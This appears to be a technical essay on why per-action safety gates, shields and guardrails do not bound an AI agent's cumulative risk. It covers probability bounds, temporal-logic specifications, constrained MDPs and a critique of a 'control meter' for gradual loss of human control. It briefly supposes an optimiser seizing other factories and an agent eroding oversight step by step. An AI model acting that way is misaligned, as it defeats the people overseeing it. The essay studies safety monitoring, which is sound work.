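Suppose a gate blocks any action whose chance of causing harm is above *p*. The chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is then at most the sum of the separate chances:

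$$\Pr[\text{harm within } n \text{ actions}] \le np$$

This is the *union bound*. It holds no matter how the risks are related, because adding the chances may count an overlap more than once but never leaves anything out.

A tighter bound applies if *p* limits the risk of each action given that no harm has happened so far. The agent gets through the first action with probability at least 1 − *p*, then through the second with probability at least 1 − *p* again, and so on:

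$$\Pr[\text{harm within } n \text{ actions}] \le 1-(1-p)^n$$

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the same product for an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They point out that the risks needn't be independent, since each factor is already conditional on the past.

The second formula applies only when each step's risk is measured given that no harm has happened so far. For example, a program could pick a random number from 1 to 100 when it starts and cause harm at the step with that number. Judged from the start, each step carries a 1% risk, but harm within 100 steps is certain. The union bound allows for this, while the second formula would give only 63%. The second formula doesn't apply here because the risk given no harm so far is already above 1% at step 2 (one in 99) and reaches 100% at the last step.

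With *p* = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the two bounds are:

| Actions | *np* | 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | no limit | 99.995% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over a million actions, the risk per action, *p*, has to be about one in a hundred million. Tests can hardly establish a figure that low, because it would take about 300 million trials without harm to support it with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 300 such trials support a limit of only about 1% per action.

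Answering each step several times and comparing the answers can reduce the error rate quickly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and all the wrong answers agree with each other. By their formula, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one wrong move per million and a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Their model was more accurate than this, and it solved the puzzle without error using a lead of three.

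The voting method depends on errors being close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves with two wrong votes in a row than independent errors would produce, and reduced the number by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Correlated errors could be a worse problem when voting on whether an action is safe, because a model that doesn't know two chemicals react will probably approve mixing them in every vote.

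### Shields without a memory

In reinforcement learning, a *shield* blocks an agent's dangerous actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common type, which allows an action if the best possible behaviour afterwards would keep the next *h* steps safe with probability at least 1 − θ. To keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores any risk the agent has already taken.

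Suppose θ is 1%. The agent may take an action with a 1% risk of immediate harm, provided that a perfectly safe course is available afterwards. At the next step, it may do the same. After 100 such actions, the chance of harm is 63%. Increasing *h* doesn't help, because the shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, but never requires it to do so.

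*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that standard probabilistic shields don't limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It adds that another popular type, which blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor, provides no safety guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by limiting the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

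### Risks that shrink

A fixed minimum risk *p* at every step, given safety so far, makes harm certain in the long run because the chance of getting through *n* steps is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which tends to zero. (A limit on risk doesn't have this effect by itself, since an agent can stay well below the limit.)

A system can avoid eventual failure if the risk per action shrinks fast enough. *RECREG* (2026) combines a shield with a trusted backup policy, much as Simplex does. It gives each step *t* its own risk limit εₜ, and the shield lets the learning agent act only if the backup could then keep the risk for the rest of the run within that limit. If the backup is safe enough from the start and the limits add up to at most ε over unlimited time, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

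For example, limits of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on add up to 1%. But by step 20 the limit is about one in a hundred million, so the agent can do almost nothing risky after that. Limits of 0.6%/*t*² also add up to about 1%, but don't become that strict until around step 775. If the limits are 1%/*t*, their sum grows without bound, and an agent that uses each limit in full is certain to cause harm eventually, though the chance is still only about 13% after a million steps.

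Setting smaller limits makes the agent safer only if it can find actions that meet them, perhaps by learning from experience. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and they aim to make the total chance of catastrophe fall towards zero as runs get longer. Most learning theory only requires the average risk per step to fall, which isn't enough. Suppose an agent's risk at each step is 10% in runs of 100 steps and 1% in runs of 10,000 steps. The average risk is ten times lower in the longer runs, but the chance of surviving a whole run falls from about one in 38,000 to practically zero.

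They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, their algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of decisions it asks about falls to zero.

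The progress may be extremely slow. If *m* numbers describe each situation and a run lasts *T* steps, the bound on the extra risk is proportional to

$$T^{-1/(2m+1)} \log T$$

With *m* = 10, this expression rises until *T* reaches about 1.3 billion and only then begins to fall.

### Choosing a cautious but plausible theory

All of this assumes that the gate knows how risky an action is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that has to estimate the risk from data. It starts with a set of theories about how the world works and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one as observations come in. The theories may disagree about how dangerous an action is, as in this invented example:

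| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| C | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| D | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of 6%, but if C is true, the real risk is five times higher. Using the highest risk that any theory predicts would always be safe if one of the theories is true, but it would let far-fetched theories block almost everything.

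Bengio and colleagues propose two compromises. One picks the theory with the largest product, here C, and uses its prediction of 30%. They prove that with enough data this estimate is never below the true risk, if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent's observations usually aren't, because they depend on its actions. The proof also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

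The other does not require independent data. It goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.05, it keeps A, B and C and again gives 30%. With α = 0.1, it drops both C and D and gives 4%, which is below the average.

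The guarantee for this rule requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with some initial probability *P*. If α is below δ*P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set throughout, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step. The proof needs no time limit because it uses a supermartingale. However, α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 5%, it must be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail has to account for very improbable theories.

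### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, which are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of counted features it has, and each pull adds random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An arm whose average reward equals the threshold would trigger an explosion on half of its pulls.

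Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each guardrail went through 10,000 episodes at various risk limits *C*. At each step, the guardrail removed every arm whose estimated risk exceeded *C*, and the episode ended early if no arms were left.

The second guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. Its estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory requires. But when α was large, most of these successes came from safer arms, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that explode half the time.

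For comparison, one guardrail "cheated" by using the true probability of an explosion. It had almost no explosions when *C* was small enough, but a high rate at *C* = 0.1. Its estimates were exactly right at every step, so better knowledge of the risks would not have helped. Bengio and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within an episode would be

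$$1-(1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

The guarantee for the second guardrail is therefore compatible with very dangerous episodes. If its estimates are high enough at every step with probability 1 − δ, and it blocks any action with an estimate above *C*, then

$$\Pr[\text{harm within } n \text{ steps}] \le \delta + 1-(1-C)^n$$

δ enters the bound once, however long the run, but *C* applies at every step. With δ = 1%, *C* = 10% and 25 steps, the bound is 94%. Lowering it to 2% would require a *C* of about 0.04%.

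In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two limits for an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail applies the first limit by withholding any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by α or more. This α is unrelated to the earlier one. The second limit covers the whole deployment. They acknowledge that many answers that each pass the guardrail could together have a larger effect, so developers must check or assume that the system meets the second limit.

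The total effect of many answers depends on how their individual effects combine. Suppose the odds of harm start at one in a million, each answer raises the log-odds by 0.01, and the increases add up. After 1,000 answers, the odds are 22,000 times as high and the chance of harm is about 2%. The paper leaves each system's designers to establish how the increases combine. For deployments of limited length, it suggests dividing the overall limit among the answers.

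### When the world model may be wrong

The same arithmetic applies to errors in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in a footnote. Suppose someone has proved that a policy is safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

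With a risk of ε = 0.0001 per step, the probability of avoiding harm throughout stays above 99% for about 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε only bounds the chance of an error at each step as judged from the start, the union bound gives the weaker guarantee 1 − *n*ε. The formula also assumes that the proof leaves no risk of harm when the model is right. If the policy still has a probability η of causing harm in that case, the guarantee falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ − η.

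The meaning of "wrong" is also unclear when the model predicts probabilities. If a model gives rain a 30% chance, neither rain nor sunshine proves it wrong. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give a suitable definition. Roughly, for every pair of matching states, whatever state one system can move to, the other must be able to move to a matching state with the same probability to within ε. The probability of any event within *n* steps then differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and some systems reach this bound.

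A looser definition can fail completely. Bian and Abate construct a chain of states in which each state behaves almost like its neighbours but the two ends behave in opposite ways. A definition that compares only the chance of entering the chain as a whole treats two systems as nearly identical even if they enter at opposite ends. Within two steps, one system is certain to reach a given state and the other is certain not to, however small ε is.

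Even with the right definition, engineers may measure ε in the wrong situations. A model might be wrong in one out of 10,000 situations in ordinary data, but a policy optimised against that model may keep returning to those situations, because optimisation favours dangerous shortcuts that the model wrongly rates as safe. The ε in the formula has to hold for the situations that this policy encounters.

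The formula can also be far too pessimistic. In the dosing example, 6 mg a day is safe for a patient who clears 5% of the drug each day but not for one who clears 4%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a patient clears only 4%, and the model is otherwise exact. Using ε = 1% for each day would guarantee only a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 days. But the model is either wrong about this patient from the first day or never wrong, so the risk stays at 1% however long the treatment lasts.

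## Writing specifications for totals and long-run behaviour

Total risk can keep growing even when a gate limits the risk of each action. To control the total, engineers have to include it in the specification, which is awkward to do in the usual specification languages.

### What temporal logic can express

Engineers often write specifications in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace. It combines facts about single states with operators for time, mainly G ("always from now on"), F ("at some point from now on"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). If *B* means that the state is harmful, then:

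- G ¬*B* means that harm never occurs.
- F *done* means that the task eventually finishes.
- G (*request* → F *answer*) means that an answer eventually follows every request.

Numbers alone are no obstacle. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, point out that a numeric variable with a limited range is just a group of true/false variables, so LTL can express "consumption is at most 10 in every state". It can even express some limits on totals. If *e* means that an agent sends an email at this step, the following formula limits it to three emails by ruling out a fourth:

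$$\neg F(e \wedge XF(e \wedge XF(e \wedge XF\,e)))$$

Written this way, a limit of a million emails needs a million and one copies of *e*. If the total can fall as well as rise, there may be no formula at all, as with "the account is never overdrawn". Any LTL formula can be turned into an automaton that reads the trace step by step and has a fixed number of states. If it has 1,000 states, at least two of the 1,001 histories consisting of 0 to 1,000 deposits of €1 must leave it in the same state, say those with 400 and 700 deposits. If 700 withdrawals of €1 follow, the first account is overdrawn and the second isn't, but the automaton must give the same verdict on both. An automaton with more states fails in the same way at a larger balance.

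### Adding a running total to the state

The standard repair changes the description of the system and leaves the logic alone. Give each action a cost *c*, and add to the state a variable *z* that starts at 0 and keeps the running total:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + c(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

We can then count every state with *z* > *b* as harmful. This makes "the total never exceeds *b*" an ordinary safety property, so all the methods from the earlier sections apply, including a gate that blocks any action that would take *z* above *b*.

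Adding the total to the state makes the system larger, because the same state with totals of 17 and 18 now counts as two states. With a limit of 10,000 units, a system of 1,000 states grows to about ten million. The total is also a counter, and counters make completeness thresholds long. If each step adds at most one unit, a bounded check needs 10,001 steps to find the first violation.

A method that needs less computation works when the system is finite and each transition changes the total by a fixed amount. The total can grow past every limit exactly when the system can reach a loop that adds more than it removes. A loop that adds 3 and later removes 2 gains 1 on every round, so repeating it will eventually exceed any limit. If there is no such loop, the largest total comes from a path that never repeats a state, and a standard shortest-path algorithm with the signs of the amounts reversed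 finds it quickly.

The engineer still has to choose the right total. In the dosing example, a lifetime budget of 120 mg would end treatment after twenty doses of 6 mg, although the patient could safely take 6 mg a day forever. Harm depends on the load, a running total that loses 5% a day. The right choice depends on whether the harm clears, and how fast.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a factory releases mercury into a lake. The lake never clears it, and the fish become unsafe to eat once it holds more than 50 kg. Write c_t for the harm added at step *t*, here the kilograms released that day. A specification can limit it in four main ways:

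| Limit | Requirement | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $c_1 + \dots + c_n \le b$ for every *n* | A burst that uses the whole budget at once |
| Sliding window of *w* steps | $c_{n-w+1} + \dots + c_n \le b$ for every *n* | Slow build-up from one window to the next |
| Discounted total | $\gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \gamma^3 c_3 + \dots \le b$, with γ below 1 | Late harm: at γ = 0.99, a harm of 1,000 at step 1,000 counts as 0.043 |
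| Long-run average | The average of $c_1, \dots, c_n$ ends up at or below *b* as *n* grows | Any finite harm, however large |

A total limit of 50 kg suits the lake, but a factory releasing 10 grams of mercury a day would reach it in less than 14 years and have to stop. (Privacy budgets, which cap how much a database's answers may reveal about anyone, run out in the same way.) People may then be tempted to reset the factory's count, which would turn the total into a series of separate budgets while the mercury already released stays in the lake.

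With a sliding window, old releases drop out of the sum and the factory can run indefinitely, which is one reason many legal limits use windows. But under a limit of 1 kg in any 365 days, the total in the lake can still pass 50 kg in the 51st year.

If the harm does clear, however, a window can provide an unbounded guarantee. Suppose a rule allows the patient at most *b* milligrams in any 14 days. The worst schedule takes the whole allowance at once every 14 days, and the load then levels off at

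$$\frac{b}{1-0.95^{14}} \approx 1.95\,b$$

With *b* = 61 mg, the load never exceeds 120 mg, however long treatment lasts. The patient can still take large single doses, but the average dose can't exceed about 4.4 mg a day, whereas a daily cap would allow 6 mg.

A discounted total reduces the weight of harm by a factor of γ per step. At γ = 0.99, a harm of 1,000 at every step from 1,001 onwards adds only 4.3 to the sum. Every 69 steps of delay halve a harm's weight, so a planner that must keep the discounted total under a limit can gain room by postponing harm. Discounting therefore largely ignores distant harm, as a fixed horizon does, but without a sharp cutoff. A harm at step 1,000 keeps at least half its weight only if γ is about 0.9993 or higher. The drug load also uses shrinking weights, but it gives the most weight to the latest dose, while discounting gives the most weight to the earliest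 harm.

Long-run averages are even worse for this purpose. If the factory dumps 1,000 tonnes on the first day and nothing afterwards, its average falls towards zero. Boker and colleagues note that the value of a long-run average doesn't depend on any finite opening part of the run, so an observer can never establish from a finite record that the factory has broken the limit. The average can tend to zero even if the harm never stops. For example, if harm occurs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it occurs 19 times in the first million steps and infinitely often overall, but its long-run average is zero.

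The average may also never settle. Suppose step 1 is harmless, steps 2 to 10 each cause one unit of harm, steps 11 to 100 are harmless, steps 101 to 1,000 are harmful, and so on. The average then swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. Boker and colleagues define two versions of the average for such cases. The first takes the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, and the second takes the highest. This run meets a harm limit of 0.1 under the first version but exceeds it under the second, so a safety specification needs the second.

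### Cumulative time in signal logics

Real standards often combine several limits. IEEE Standard 1547-2018 covers small generators, such as solar installations, that feed the electricity grid. A generator may never push the voltage above 2.0 times the normal peak. In any one-minute window, the voltage may spend at most 1.6 milliseconds above 1.7 times that peak, 3 milliseconds above 1.4 times and 16 milliseconds above 1.3 times. Because these limits apply to any one-minute window, a generator can't use 1.6 milliseconds at the end of one clock minute and 1.6 more at the start of the next.

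*Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities and time intervals, so that engineers can write conditions like "the voltage stays below 1.3 for the next minute". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator for accumulated time:

$$C_I^{\tau}\,\varphi$$

A cumulative-time requirement is true if φ holds for at least τ units of time within the interval *I*, in one stretch or in many. To limit how long a condition holds, one sets a minimum time for its opposite. For example, a voltage sampled every 0.1 milliseconds has 600,000 samples in a minute. Requiring it to be below 1.7 in at least 599,984 of them allows at most 16 samples, or 1.6 milliseconds, at 1.7 or above. Chen and colleagues also apply the logic to an artificial pancreas, where episodes of low blood sugar can each be brief but happen too often.

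The paper argues that ordinary STL can't express such conditions. This seems too strong for sampled signals, since a formula could list every forbidden combination of samples. But there are about 5 × 10⁸³ ways to choose 17 samples out of 600,000, so nobody could write that formula down, and the new operator is a real gain.

The logic also gives a margin, the amount by which every measurement could change without altering the verdict. Suppose a signal has to be above 1 in at least four of seven samples. It is above by 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in six of them and below by 1 in the other. The margin is the fourth-largest of these differences, which is 3. (The worked example in the paper gives 4, apparently by mistake.)

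This margin doesn't show when a time allowance is nearly used up. Two generators that normally run at exactly the nominal peak both have a margin of 0.7, even if one has had no overvoltage in the past minute and the other has spent 1.5 of its 1.6 milliseconds above 1.7. Another 0.2 milliseconds of overvoltage would put only the second in breach, so a monitor would have to report the remaining time separately. Because every window is finite, a generator can also use its full 1.6 milliseconds every minute and comply indefinitely, while spending about 14 minutes a year above 1.7.

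### Limits on expected harm

When the outcome of an action is partly random, a limit can apply to every run or only to the average over runs. The usual framework for planning under such limits takes the average. In a *Markov decision process*, each action in each state leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. The constrained version, which Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats at book length, has a controller minimise one expected cost while keeping others within limits:

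$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b_k \;\text{ for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here *c* is the cost to minimise and each d_k is a cost with its own limit. The sums can be totals, discounted totals or long-run averages. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, treats expected discounted cost as a special case of expected total cost. Discounting by γ gives the same expected cost as a run in which each further step takes place only with probability γ. A discount of 0.99 is therefore appropriate if the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and all harm ends with it, which is true of few systems.

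Because the limits apply to expected values, they allow rare disasters. A policy that causes 1,000 units of harm in one run in a hundred, and none in the others, meets a limit of 10.

Limits on long-run averages also lead to policies that look odd. Suppose a delivery robot works in a town where driving fast earns €10 a day and causes 2 units of harm, while driving slowly earns nothing and causes none. If harm is limited to an average of 1 unit a day, the best policy is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to drive fast or slowly. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that when there are *K* limits on long-run averages, some optimal policy randomises in at most *K* states, and that a linear program can find it. The proof assumes that every fixed policy eventually settles into the same pattern of behaviour wherever it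 starts.

Now suppose the robot is first sent to town A or town B, with equal probability, and stays there for good. In town B, driving fast causes the same harm but earns only €4. The best plan under the same limit is to drive fast every day in A and never in B. Expected harm is 1 unit a day and expected income is €5. But in half of all runs the robot causes 2 units a day for ever, twice the limit.

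Someone who replanned in town A would have the robot drive fast only half the time. The original plan therefore violates *Bellman's principle*, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from wherever the plan has led. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can lead to such violations, and that limits on each run don't. If every run has to average at most 1 unit a day, the robot drives fast half the time in both towns and expected income falls to €3.50. A limit on each run seems clearly better for harm that people in town A would suffer.

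### Which limits a computer can check

One can add totals to the logic instead of the system. Boker and colleagues study finite systems whose states carry numbers, and formulas that may include conditions such as "the sum so far is at least *c*" or "the average so far is at least *c*". Whether a general procedure can check these formulas depends on which temporal operators surround the conditions.

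It can if the operators refer only to the next step, to some reachable state or to every reachable state. This covers any requirement that a running total never pass a limit, as well as their example of a reliable system: in every reachable state, at least 95% of the outputs so far have been correct and the energy level hasn't fallen below zero.

The procedure works because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If transition *i* adds v_i and a path takes it x_i times, the total is v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, and a further formula can require that the counts form a connected path. This turns the problem into a question in *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without general multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that such questions are decidable. The procedure takes triply exponential time in the worst case, and Boker and colleagues show that no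 method is likely to do much better for the full logic. It is far easier to look for a loop that adds to a single total.

If the logic can also express "some run satisfies this at every step" or "until", no procedure can check all of its formulas. LTL with running totals is undecidable for this reason. In the proof, two totals serve as the memory of a simple computer. The computer's program has to test whether a total is zero, which the finite system can't do. The system instead guesses the result of each test, and the formula picks out the run in which every guess is right. A procedure that could check all such formulas could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. "Every deficit is eventually repaid" needs operators from this undecidable logic, although a particular case may still be easy to check.

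LTL with long-run averages, on the other hand, is decidable, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. A long-run average has the same value from every point in a run, so the checker can handle averages separately from the temporal operators. The proof also uses the fact that inserting a fixed detour at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on leaves the average unchanged. This is a problem for safety, since the detour could do harm every time. Of the limits that Boker and colleagues combine with full LTL, only the limit on long-run averages is decidable, and it ignores any finite amount of harm.

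### Specifications that a system can fully meet

Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a specification in their framework may not include "unbounded evaluations of the world-state". They explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, because this relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A system that has to maximise a company's total profit can always score higher, so it always has a reason to take more resources or more risk. The specification "release at most 50 kg of mercury" avoids this pressure. The total released has no natural maximum, but comparing it with a limit gives a yes or no answer, and a factory that has released 20 kg gains nothing under the specification by cutting back further.

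A bounded score isn't enough by itself. For any positive profit, the score

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+\text{profit}}$$

always stays below 1, yet it ranks outcomes exactly as profit does, so the pressure remains. The same can happen with probabilities. A system that maximises the chance of keeping the lake below 50 kg can always try to move from 99.9% to 99.99%, perhaps by taking control of the other factories on the shore. A requirement of "at least 99%" leaves it no reason to do so once it has reached 99%. The fixed permissible range in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework works this way, provided that the system doesn't also try to maximise its score.

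The specification must also define whose releases count. A limit on all the mercury in the lake protects the fish, but if other factories are polluting the lake, the system may be able to comply only by interfering with them. A limit on the factory's own releases avoids this, though the fish may still become unsafe.

### A meter for lost human control

Nayebi applies a running total to something much harder to measure than mercury. An AI agent might weaken human control gradually, through many steps that each seem tolerable. To represent this, Nayebi adds a "control meter" *L* to the state. It starts at 0, and at 1 people have lost control completely. Each action adds a drift η(a), a number from 0 to 1 that the designer assigns according to the action's risk, plus random noise ξ that averages zero:

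$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\; L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}$$

A corrigible agent, by Nayebi's definition, never takes an action that makes the expected value of the meter higher than doing nothing would. Doing nothing has a drift of 0. Nayebi concludes that the meter is a supermartingale as long as the agent doesn't fail, and that over *T* rounds

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{t<T} L_t > \lambda\Big] \le e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$$

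The drift doesn't fit this claim. It can't be negative, so an action is no worse than doing nothing only if its drift is exactly 0. The only exception is when the meter is already at 1 and has no noise, because there is then no control left to lose. If the designer gives sending an email a drift of 0.001, the agent is never allowed to send one. Nayebi writes that individual drifts can be as large as the designer allows, but the agent could never take actions with such drifts.

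The theorem's definition of failure also misses accumulated harm. An agent fails if it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Suppose a person approves 1,000 honest, reversible actions, each with a drift of 0.001. The agent never fails, but apart from noise the meter rises from 0 to 1. The meter was meant to catch this kind of harm. The penalty for irreversible steps would catch it only if the designer included the meter among the quantities that the penalty tracks.

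The expected value of a supermartingale never rises, so if the meter is a supermartingale that starts at 0 and can't go below 0, it must stay at 0 for ever. Any noise makes this impossible, because the meter can move up from 0 but not down. If the noise in each round is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the meter averages about 0.25 after 1,000 rounds and takes about 10,000 rounds, on average, to reach 1, even if the agent does nothing.

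Suppose the supermartingale claim were true anyway. For complete loss of control, λ = 1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is

$$e^{-1/2000} \approx 0.9995$$

Nayebi correctly describes the probability of losing control as "strictly bounded away from 1", but a guarantee that it is at most 99.95% is almost useless. The bound is already 61% after one round and 95% after ten. It is weak because the proof allows the meter to move by as much as 1 in a single round. If each change were at most 0.01 and the meter could go below 0, the same inequality would give a bound of 0.7% for 1,000 rounds, but 61% for 10,000.

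Nayebi's separate bound on the probability of failure also weakens over time because of discounting. The agent maximises a discounted score of four safety terms and a task term, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. A failure in a late round hardly lowers this score, so even a nearly optimal agent might allow one. The bound for round *t* therefore grows in proportion to 1/γᵗ.

The theorem also applies only when discounting is very heavy. It requires the smallest safety margin, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest possible score in one round. *M* is the sum of the four safety weights and a task term, so it is more than 4α₄, and the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi puts the threshold as high as 1/3 and suggests clipping the rewards when γ is higher, but clipping would also shrink the margin. At γ = 0.1, the bound for a run of ten rounds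 multiplies the agent's modelling and planning errors by about 1.1 billion.

The meter could still be useful as an ordinary total budget. For example, a gate could allow an action only if the meter stayed below 0.5, which would give the agent about 500 actions that each add 0.001. To run longer, the agent would need a way to lower the meter, such as an audit in which people withdraw access it no longer needs. Nayebi's definition does not allow this, because no action can have a negative drift. With such audits, the meter would behave like the drug load, and the safe rate of risky actions would depend on how much control each audit actually restored.

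## When every step is permitted but the sequence is harmful

A running total of harm catches a harmful sequence only if each step adds a measurable amount, and sometimes no single step does. Suppose drugs A and B are each safe alone, but anyone who takes both in the same month will fall ill. A pharmacist who checks each prescription separately will find nothing wrong with either.

### Checks that don't compose

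Following the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), write an agent's history after *t* steps as a list of its actions *a*, each paired with the observation *o* that came back:

$$\tau_t = ((a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_t,o_t))$$

A specification divides these histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A per-action check *composes* if a history is acceptable whenever every action in it passed the check. The pharmacist's check does not compose, because each action in "A, then B" passes but the history is unacceptable.

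A per-action check is enough if it enforces an inductive invariant that rules out the harm, as the gate on the drug load did. The check needs access to everything in the current state that bears on the harm, and refusing an action must also preserve the invariant. In the pharmacy, the state is a list of what each patient has taken in the past month, and the invariant is that nobody has taken both drugs. A pharmacist with that list refuses either drug to anyone who has taken the other.

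A check with access to the whole history can in principle enforce any safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, as long as refusing actions is enough to prevent the harm. But if two different histories give a check the same information, it returns the same verdict after both. When an action is safe after one and harmful after the other, the check therefore either blocks a safe action or allows a harmful one.

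The pharmacist is in this position if the shop keeps no record of earlier sales. Even good records don't help if the patient has two, one under a former name, or buys A at one pharmacy and B at another. Suppose 1,000 people ask for B and ten of them have taken A. Without the history, the pharmacist can protect those ten only by also turning away the other 990.

A shared record solves this only if pharmacists check and update it in a single step. Otherwise two pharmacists could look up the same patient at the same moment, find no earlier sale, and each sell one of the drugs.

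An agent can also do harm by leaving something undone, and then there is no action to block. For example, it might take a database offline to copy it, then end the task without restarting it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* is about using guard models, which judge another model's behaviour, to identify unfulfilled obligations like this one. Once a guard model finds one, a gate can stop the agent from ending the task until the database is running again.

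### Parfit's harmless torturers

In the pharmacy, nobody would say that selling drug A was wrong. Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which everyone taking part knows the combined effect of the steps. The case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the New Statesman has retold it for general readers. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start the day already in mild pain. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns the dial on that victim's machine a thousand times, until the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns all thousand dials by one notch. Every dial still moves a thousand notches by the end of the day, so the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

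A check that blocks a button press only if it would make any victim perceptibly worse off will allow all thousand presses. This leaves open whether any of the presses is wrong.

One argument for answering yes is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer still causes a thousand notches of pain, now spread over a thousand people, so by this count nothing has improved. Parfit thought it a mistake to dismiss effects because nobody can perceive them. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, and connects the question to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak, which had slight, painless and allegedly imperceptible effects on many people.

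Someone who believes that pain can't be worse unless it feels worse needs a different reason to call each torturer's act wrong. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Parfit's view that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Applying this test requires knowing which set an act belongs to. The torturers know this, but a clerk or an AI agent that receives one part of a task may not. In that case, it seems fairer to blame whoever divided up the task.

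A gate that checks the dial's setting, rather than each press, can prevent severe pain without identifying a wrong act. Suppose it stops the machines from going past 100 notches. The first hundred torturers' presses take effect and the 101st is blocked, although it is no worse than the first.

Stopping a single torturer would spare each victim only a tiny increase in pain. Even so, *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that in some cases a person about to inflict a tiny harm on each of many people may be liable to be killed to defend them.

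### How harmless answers reveal a secret

Researchers understand failures of composition best in databases. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health care and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. Suppose the count rises from 12 to 13 on the day a new employee starts. Each count describes the whole workforce, but the two counts and the date together suggest that the new employee is pregnant.

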